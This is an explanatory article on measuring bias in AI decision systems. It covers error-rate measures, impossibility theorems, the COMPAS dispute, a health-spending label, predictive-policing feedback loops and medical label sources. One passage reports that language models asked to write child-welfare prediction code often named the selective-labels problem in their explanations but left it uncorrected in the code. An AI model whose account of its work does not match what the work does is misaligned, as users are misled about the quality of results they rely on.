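# Measuring and reducing bias in AI systems, and checking the labels they are judged by

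## What bias, ground truth and accuracy mean in an evaluation

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic error in its outputs, or a systematic difference in how it treats groups of people. Researchers study it mostly in systems that sort people or content, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, ranks job applicants or reads medical scans. To measure it, they compare the system's outputs with labels, the answers recorded for each example. The labels an evaluation treats as correct are called its ground truth, even when some of them are wrong.

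There are several reasonable ways to count a system's errors, and which group appears worse off can depend on the method used. The ground truth can also be wrong, sometimes more often for one group than for another, and then every error count based on it is wrong too.

### Where an accuracy figure comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with a label for each. The evaluator runs the system on all of them, counts an output as correct if it matches the label, and divides the number of matches by the number of examples to get the accuracy. A system that matches 172 of 200 labels has an accuracy of 86%. Every example has the same weight, and a mismatch counts against the system even when the label is wrong.

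Even at face value, the 86% can be read in two ways. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is less certain because the 200 examples are only one sample from that population. For the system above, the usual formula for a proportion gives a margin of about five percentage points either side of 86%. NIST, which analysed 22 language models, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

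Average accuracy does not show errors by group, so a system can fail a small group often and still score well. It counts different kinds of error, such as a false accusation and a missed offence, as if they were the same. It cannot reveal wrong labels, because it is calculated by comparing the system's outputs with those labels. It also treats an error as equally harmful to everyone. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this problem with lending, where being refused a loan for education affects a person's life more than being refused one for a vacation home.

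Accuracy scores also leave out the conditions of use. In a 2026 comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University called accuracy necessary but insufficient. They had tested 14 recent models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. Their results, which they describe as preliminary, agree with field reports that AI agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

### The confusion matrix

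Suppose a system flags people who may have an infection, and everyone it flags must isolate for two weeks. It screens 100 people in group A, 50 of whom are infected, and 100 people in group B, 20 of whom are infected. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. Assume for now that the labels are right.

A confusion matrix is a two-by-two table of the label (infected or not) against the output (flagged or not). Its four cells are the first four rows below, and the other rows are calculated from them.

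| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (infected, flagged) | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives (infected, not flagged) | 10 | 4 |
| False positives (healthy, flagged) | 10 | 4 |
| True negatives (healthy, not flagged) | 40 | 76 |
| Accuracy (correct outputs ÷ everyone) | 80% | 92% |
| Selection rate (flagged ÷ everyone) | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate (true positives ÷ infected) | 80% | 80% |
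| False positive rate (false positives ÷ healthy) | 20% | 5% |
| False discovery rate (false positives ÷ flagged) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share (false positives ÷ everyone) | 10% | 4% |

The last three rows are easy to mix up because they count the same wrongly flagged people, ten in group A and four in group B, and differ only in what they divide by. A healthy person cares about the false positive rate, the chance of being isolated needlessly, which is one in five in group A and one in twenty in group B. Someone who has just been flagged cares about the false discovery rate, the chance that the flag is wrong, which is 20% in both groups. Its complement, 80%, is the precision, often called positive predictive value. A health office can use the false positive share to estimate how many needless isolations to expect per hundred residents. This share can be low even when the false positive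 rate is high. If 95 of 100 people were infected and the system flagged all five healthy ones, the false positive share would be 5% and the false positive rate 100%.

Across the two groups, the system gives 172 correct outputs out of 200, which is the 86% from before. Whether it disadvantages group A depends on the measure. It does by twelve points in accuracy and by a factor of four in false positive rate, but the groups have the same true positive rate and false discovery rate. Their selection rates also differ, and an auditor of hiring software would divide 20% by 50% to get an impact ratio of 0.4.

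### Why the measures conflict

It is tempting to think that better tuning would make all these rows equal. It can't, and a few lines of algebra show why. Write p for a group's base rate, N for its size, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The system produces TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. Precision is the share of true positives among all flags, so the ratio of false to true positives equals (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Put the two expressions into that ratio, cancel N and solve:

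FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) derived this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* while studying scores that predict reoffending. In the infection example, the second and third factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The first factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rate must be 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

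Making the two groups equal on one row of the table makes them unequal on another. If group B's false positive rate rises to 20% and its true positive rate stays at 80%, the system flags 16 healthy people and 16 infected ones. Half of group B's flags are then wrong, compared with a fifth of group A's. If the system instead flags 50 people in each group to make the selection rates equal, at least 30 of group B's flags must be wrong, because only 20 people in that group are infected. A better test could lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, matching group B's, while still catching 40 infected people. But about 94% of group A's flags would then be right, compared with 80% of group B's.

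Suppose a yes-or-no flag has the same precision in two groups with different base rates. If it catches some true cases but also raises some false alarms, its false positive and true positive rates cannot both be equal across the groups. If it raises no false alarms, the false positive rate is zero in both groups and the true positive rates can also be equal, even if the system misses many cases.

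*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the corresponding result for scores that state a probability. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, which means that 30% of the people given a score of 30% should have the property, whichever group they belong to. The second is that people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who lack it. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the available information determines each person's outcome with certainty. The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

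Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) extend this result in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They show that when base rates are unequal, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy even two of three common requirements: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for a given score. They also prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify fairness, because some further criterion fails whenever the two groups' data differ in any way, even if the base rates are equal. Psychologists who studied educational and employment tests found the same incompatibilities in the 1960s and 1970s.

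How much this matters in practice depends on how exact the equality has to be. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) points to experiments on 18 real datasets in which allowing a small gap left plenty of models that were roughly fair on several of the conflicting measures. This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because its approximate version concerns what happens as the permitted gap shrinks towards zero. A tolerance of a few points can leave room for such models when base rates are close, but it leaves much less when they are as far apart as 50% and 20%.

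### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that the company Northpointe sold to American courts as an estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and took a new arrest within two years as the label. Their counts give these figures:

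| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (missed reoffenders) | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have received a low one. Northpointe relied on precision, which was similar in the two groups, since about six in ten defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again in each. Other critics of the report showed that the score was roughly calibrated. ProPublica answered that such figures are useful to the judges who use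 the score, but that defendants wrongly classed as future criminals see it differently.

Both sets of figures are right. The identity shows that with similar precision and base rates of 51% and 39%, the two groups had to have different error rates. If both groups had the precision (61%) and true positive rate (63%) that COMPAS achieved on all defendants together, the false positive rates would still be a little over 40% for black defendants and about 26% for white defendants. So most of the gap that ProPublica found follows from the recorded base rates, and Northpointe could not have removed it without giving up equal precision.

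The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants is then the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the two penalties are twelve months apart, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who are not arrested again would get about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who are not arrested again.

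*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset included too many reoffenders because of a mistake in how it was built. Correcting the mistake lowered the base rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only from people with the same outcome. It does change precision, which depends on the proportion of people with each outcome. An error in the data can therefore weaken one side's evidence without weakening the other's.

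### When one group's labels are wrong

In the infection example, all the labels were right. But the laboratory test behind them could also react to a harmless relative of the infection that is common in group A. If eight of the ten healthy people whom the system flagged in group A tested positive for this reason, the record would list them as infected, even though neither they nor the system had changed.

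| | Group A, true | Group A, as recorded | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 58% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 4% | 20% |

Healthy people in group A are still four times as likely to face needless isolation, but the recorded false positive rates no longer show this, as they are 2 out of 42 and 4 out of 80, both about 5%. The records also show a gap that does not exist, because flags now seem to be wrong 4% of the time in group A and 20% of the time in group B. An auditor with these labels would report that healthy people fare equally well in both groups and would try to improve the system for group B. Overall accuracy has risen from 86% to 90%.

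This is group-dependent label error, which means that labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, describe the mechanism by comparing the observed confusion matrix with the true one. A wrong label changes a person's recorded outcome but not the system's output, so the selection rate in the example stays at 50%. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, counts this as a practical advantage of comparing selection rates, because, unlike comparing error rates, it does not require reliable ground truth. However, a selection rate cannot show whether any flag was right.

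The same doubt applies to the COMPAS figures, because an arrest is a proxy label, a recorded stand-in for the offence that courts care about. Fogliato and colleagues considered the case where white defendants reoffended as often as black defendants, but more of the white defendants' offences did not lead to arrest. Under most assumptions about which white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the error gaps between the groups would be larger than the recorded ones.

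Label errors can distort measurements of bias even when they are random and spread evenly over everyone. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, kept a trained model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. On an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. In every dataset, calibration error changed more for the smaller group than for the larger one, so random label errors can create an apparent difference between groups. When label error rates differ between groups, the errors also skew the measurement in a particular direction. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that a classifier that looks fair on such labels has unequal true error rates, and that the gap is proportional to the difference between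 the groups' label error rates. The gap is larger when the classifier fits the bad labels more closely.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested how biased labels distort the measured gap between groups, using data for which they knew the correct labels. They used 30,000 photographs of faces in which each label is an outline of a region of the image. They left the men's outlines alone, shrank a growing share of the women's, trained models on the result, and scored each model by how much its predicted region overlapped the labelled one. When the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the original outlines, but fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the altered ones. They call this the biased ruler effect. Biased labels can also make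 a gap look larger than it is. When they enlarged half of the affected group's outlines, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true one was 1.7.

The errors in that experiment were artificial, and real annotators' errors will be less regular. Most evaluators also lack a clean set of labels to compare with. As a substitute, Parikh and colleagues looked for places where a model confidently predicted something different from the label it was given. With half of the women's outlines shrunken, this check gave a suspected error rate of 15% for women and about 3% for men, so it identified the right group. The check worked less well when they shrank all of the women's outlines, because the model had learned the error as if it were correct.

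### Statistical bias and unfair treatment

People who argue about a "biased" system often mean different things by the word. In statistics, a bias is an error that tends in one direction, unlike random error, which balances out on average. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST publication, stress that such bias can arise without prejudice or intent. American courts use the word differently, distinguishing disparate treatment, a decision that treats someone less favourably because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice that harms one group disproportionately.

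Mitchell and colleagues similarly distinguish statistical bias from societal bias in data. Statistical bias includes samples that do not represent the population and measurements that err more for some groups. Their example of such a measurement is a credit history that counts only loans from formal banks, which understates how reliably immigrants who borrowed informally have repaid. Societal bias can be present even in accurate data. They argue that crime figures would still reflect how a society defines crime even if someone could measure crime without error.

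Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, draw the same distinction for lawyers and give an example of labelling bias. Junior attorneys who review batches of almost entirely irrelevant documents tend to mark some as relevant anyway, because finding none feels like not doing the job. Emory and Grossman also write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which seems too strong. In the infection example, correctly labelled data contain no statistical error, yet healthy people in group A still isolate four times as often as healthy people in group B. Whether that is unfair depends on factors outside the confusion matrix, such as why the infection is more common in group A (crowded housing, say) and who pays for the two weeks at home.

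Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately represent an unequal population. They advise evaluators to state what they assume about the causes of differences between groups before comparing the numbers. A system could also have identical error rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants and still unlawfully reject a disabled applicant. As Schwartz and colleagues explain, the Americans with Disabilities Act protects a person whom a test screens out because of a disability, and it can oblige an employer to change the test for that one applicant.

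## Health spending and arrests used as labels

In the COMPAS data, arrests stood in for offences, but an arrest records what the police did. Similarly, a medical bill records the care that doctors and hospitals provided, which may be less than the patient needed. Developers use arrests and bills as proxy labels because institutions already hold millions of these records. If an institution treated groups differently, a system can predict such labels accurately in every group and still misjudge the people in one group.

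### A health score trained on spending

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients likely to need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital.

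The software's inputs were a year of insurance claims, which included each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

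Obermeyer and colleagues studied the scores, claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and White patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score reflected need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

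To see how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, in a sample that was about 12% Black.

The simulation that produced the higher figure, 46.5%, used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the hospital calculates the score. It also never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient. The figure therefore indicates how much sicker Black patients had to be to qualify, and they would make up a smaller share of the patients selected by a real score with a better label. Some later accounts instead treat 46.5% as the result of a better label. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), for example, write in *AI Audits Need a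 Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced it.

A routine check of predicted against actual cost would have found the score well calibrated for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Spending failed as a measure of need because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more of the spending on their care went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including problems with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of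 Black patients. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of spending would therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

### Training the same model on other labels

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

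| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained on, but the models' predictive performance differed by only a few percentage points. The Black share of the selected patients, however, nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. The last model was worse at finding expensive patients, since those it selected account for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model.

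Doctors' judgement corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, since nothing else had changed. It is weaker evidence that the new index measures need correctly, because chronic conditions enter the records only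 when a doctor diagnoses them. Patients with poor access to care may be sicker than the index indicates.

### Health scores since 2019

Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed the algorithm, according to a statement by Senator Ron Wyden (2024). In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm, sold as Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes the company's reply that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but it did not settle whether hospitals should use predicted cost to decide who gets help.

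Five years later, in written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, though he gave no count. He also said that many developers still sold cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". At the hearing, he said it was unclear whether the algorithm from his study was still on the market (KFF Health News, *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*). He proposed that public health programmes pay only for tools whose developers state plainly what the output predicts, and that those predictions be tested on independent data, overall and by group.

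American law now addresses such tools directly, but mostly through their inputs. A 2024 federal rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids health providers from discriminating through these tools on the basis of race, sex, age or disability, among other traits, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure those traits. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex as inputs, so this duty would cover it, but its fault lay in using health spending as the label. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against racial discrimination, after a court struck down its provisions on gender identity.

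### Why arrests are a poor record of crime

An offence leads to an arrest only if someone notices it, the police respond and an officer decides to detain a suspect. Each step depends on the place and the people involved. Officers see more offences where they patrol more, and residents who distrust the police may report fewer. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) concludes that police records reflect a mixture of offending, police strategy and relations between the police and the community.

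Lum and Isaac measured the difference in Oakland, California, using drug crime because a 2011 national health survey provided a source of information other than arrests. They applied the survey's results on drug use to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

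The comparison is imperfect because the survey was national, some users conceal their drug use, and people do not always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. These problems could change the estimates considerably, but they would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold difference.

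### Outcomes seen only for selected people

Even an accurate label may exist for only some people. A court can learn whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases that person. An employer sees the job performance of only the applicants it hires, and police learn the contents of only the cars they search. Researchers call these selective labels, because an earlier decision determined who has one. Labels from past welfare investigations have the same limitation.

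Suppose police stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups, and 100 in each group carry something illegal. They search 400 drivers from the first group and 100 from the second, choosing at random within each group. They can expect to find 40 offenders in the first group and 10 in the second. If everyone else is recorded as innocent, the data will show offending rates of about 4% and 1%, although the true rate is 10% in both groups.

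An analyst could avoid this by counting only the drivers whom police searched, which gives the correct 10% for each group. But this works only because the officers chose at random. Suppose that in the second group they searched the 100 most nervous drivers and found 30 offenders. The offending rate would be 30% among those drivers and about 8% among the other 900. If the database does not record nervousness, a model trained on the searches cannot correct for the difference.

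The earlier decision can also change the outcome. Suppose child-welfare staff receive calls about 100 children in serious danger, 40 of whom would be referred again without help. Staff choose 80 of the children at random, investigate their cases, and provide services that cut their risk of another referral to 10%. The records then contain 8 further referrals among the 80 and 8 among the other 20, or 16% overall. Another 100 children are in less danger and receive no services, and 20% of them are referred again. A model trained on these records will rate the children in serious danger as safer than the children in less danger.

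Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a remedy. To predict what would happen without services, train only on cases that received none. In the example this gives the correct risks of 40% and 20%. In symbols, with X for the recorded facts about a case, T = 0 for no intervention, Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome without intervention:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

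The equation holds only if, within each group of cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to intervene is unrelated to the risk and some cases had no intervention. The first assumption would fail if staff heard something alarming on the telephone, acted on it and never wrote it down.

Analysts increasingly leave such choices to AI. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. Without guidance, none of the first six models tested handled the problem correctly in child welfare or health care. Five newer models handled it correctly in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, they mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not correct it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99%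 to 100% of responses were correct. For the newer models, a simple description of how decisions affect outcomes was usually enough.

### How patrols create their own evidence

In prediction systems that direct police patrols, today's decisions determine which labels exist tomorrow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse this feedback loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. They imagine one officer and two neighbourhoods, here called North and South. The urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day has three steps:

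1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. Put the ball back and, if the officer found a crime, add another of the same colour.

The officer in this model is unbiased and equally good at finding crime in both places. Suppose crime is equally common in the two neighbourhoods, but past policing has left 60 balls for North and 40 for South. If the officer makes 100 visits in those proportions and finds a crime on half of them, the urn gains 30 balls for North and 20 for South. The totals are now 90 and 60, so North still has 60% of the balls and gets 60% of the visits. In a real run, North's share drifts up or down by chance, but it has no tendency to move towards the correct 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a probability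 distribution set by the starting numbers of balls.

When crime rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to North and 20% of visits to South. To match patrols to crime, police should make two-thirds of their visits to South. The urn starts with 100 balls of each colour. Police make 1,000 visits per round, and each recorded crime adds a ball of that area's colour at the end of the round. In round one, 500 visits to North produce 50 records and 500 visits to South produce 100. South now has 200 of the 350 balls, so it gets 57% of the visits in round two. The table continues the calculation using average results, and its last column applies the correction explained below.

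| Round | Visits to South, no correction | Visits to South, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 55% |
| 3 | 62% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 59% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 6 | 70% | 61% |
| Long run | 100% | 67% |

The uncorrected system improves for the first few rounds, so a short trial would look encouraging. In round five, South's share passes the correct level and keeps rising, because South now has both more crime per visit and more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that even with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends the officer only to the second neighbourhood. In this version of the model, the neighbourhood with slightly more crime ends up with all the visits even if it started with fewer records. The starting records determine the outcome only when the crime rates are equal.

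The correction is to discard some of the records that patrols produce. If 90% of visits go to one neighbourhood, nine times as many discoveries there are what equal crime rates would produce. So the police drop 90% of the records from that neighbourhood and 10% of those from the other. In general they keep each record with a probability equal to the share of visits that went to the other neighbourhood. If s is South's share of visits, the average number of new records per visit is:

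South: s × 20% × (1 − s)
North: (1 − s) × 10% × s

The factor s × (1 − s) appears in both lines, so the ratio of new records matches the ratio of the crime rates, 2 to 1, regardless of where patrols have been sent. Weighting each record less where patrols are more frequent has the same effect. Survey statisticians have long used such weights when some people are more likely to be sampled than others.

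Residents' reports of crime do not depend on where the officer went, so they weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. If reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as patrol discoveries, the paper's formula gives South 73% of visits in the long run, still above the correct 67%.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from two areas of Oakland, using past records as the starting balls and estimated drug use as the true rates. Police following those rates would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the area with more drug use. When only patrol discoveries were added, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%. The same correction worked on PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, though its predictions remained noisy. The correction relies on police finding the same proportion of offences in each area. If officers search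 harder in one neighbourhood, the corrected system will count the extra discoveries as extra crime.

### From simulations to real deployments

PredPol's algorithm, adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks, temporarily raises its estimate of the risk of crime near each recorded crime. Lum and Isaac ran it on Oakland's records of drug crimes for each day of 2011. Black residents would have had police sent to their areas at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted places by 20%, and fed the extra records back into the program. Its predictions for those places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

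The policing described here was simulated. Oakland had turned down predictive policing, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported, and PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum answers that drug crime was a test case, chosen because a health survey provided data to compare with the police records.

A more serious objection is that most such systems use victims' reports of burglaries, robberies and other crimes. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue that any feedback loop would then lead police towards places where residents are asking for help. Lum replies that reporting also varies between neighbourhoods. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) review a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that supports this point. The simulated system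 marked fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the true amount of crime. When a system uses victims' reports, the harm can therefore be too little protection rather than too much policing.

Brantingham and colleagues also report a field experiment in which officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol between 2011 and 2013. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days and a human analyst drew it on the others, and the officers did not know which. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime also occurred there, so arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

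This is better evidence of what officers did than a simulation would be, but it answers a narrower question. The comparison was with human analysts, whose maps could have been biased in the same way, and Brantingham and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Because the two kinds of day alternated in the same divisions, a slow drift in the crime records would have affected both and might not have appeared as a difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to systems that predict drug crime or arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop PredPol's algorithm.

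Journalists later obtained predictions that PredPol had made for police departments. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software directed patrols to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average share of Latino residents and twice its share of low-income residents, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). This confirms that the predictions fell unequally across neighbourhoods in practice, but showing how far they departed from the true pattern of crime would require a measure of crime from outside the police records.

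Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that the direction of the bias can also vary. When they used all recorded crime from 2018 and 2019, the loop moved patrols towards White neighbourhoods. PredPol's method was fairer and more accurate on average than ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, but its bias grew faster. A city therefore cannot assume that Oakland's result applies to it, or that going back to simpler methods would remove the loop.

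### Checking a proxy label

The most direct check is to obtain a second measure of the target and compare groups at the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions and blood tests. This may require only a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a study of a method for finding biased labels, re-examined the choice between costs and chronic conditions and could identify the less biased label from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

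The second measure should not depend on the same institution's decisions. A recorded diagnosis is closer to illness than a bill is, but a doctor must still have noticed the disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on blood tests. Each model chooses 10% of the people without a diagnosis for testing. For diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed cases among non-White participants, while the one trained on blood tests found 89%. The figure for White participants did not change.

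The improvement came from testing 74% of non-white people without a diagnosis instead of 26%. In both versions, only about 3% of the non-white people chosen had the disease, barely more than the 2.6% expected from random testing. The better label corrected how the model divided tests between the groups, but did little to help it identify which non-white people had the disease.

Where no such measurement exists, an independent survey can show whether the records are plausible. Surveys of crime victims include offences that nobody reported to the police. They are most useful when they give figures for small areas, as the Bogotá survey did for districts. The main American victim survey gives national estimates, which show how much crime goes unrecorded but not in which neighbourhoods.

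Surveys cannot supply the missing outcomes of particular people. To learn those, an institution has to choose some cases at random, including some its system would have passed over, and find out what happens. In the drivers example, searching 200 randomly chosen people from each group would put the offending rate at about 10% in both, give or take four percentage points. But it would also mean searching about 360 innocent people, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants just to collect data. Courts and employers can limit the risk by randomising only among borderline cases, but then they learn nothing about the rest. A hospital can do this more easily, because it can offer a health assessment to a random sample of the patients its score ranked low.

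## Medical images checked against panels, biopsies and follow-up

A laboratory can usually determine whether a mole is cancerous, but a biopsy means cutting into a patient, and follow-up takes years. Developers who need labels for 100,000 images therefore often use an easier method. Whichever method they choose is the test's reference standard. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that reporting guidance for medical AI now recommends that term over "ground truth" where labels can be uncertain.

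### Six sources of labels

The table lists the usual sources from weakest to strongest, for the question of whether a patient has a disease.

| Source | Procedure | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Report text | Software or a person extracts findings from the doctor's written report | Findings the doctor did not mention, and conclusions that came from the patient's history, not the image |
| One reader | A specialist labels the image | Slips and personal habits |
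| Majority vote | Several readers label independently and the commonest answer wins | Anything that most readers miss |
| Adjudication | Readers label independently, then discuss disagreements until they agree | Mistakes that all of them made at first, pressure from a senior colleague, and disease the image does not show |
| Biopsy | A pathologist examines tissue | Disagreement between pathologists, and no label for patients whom nobody biopsied |
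| Later outcome | Researchers wait to see whether disease appears | Disease that began after the image, or that never causes symptoms |

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that even tissue examination, the accepted standard in dermatology, reaches only moderate agreement.

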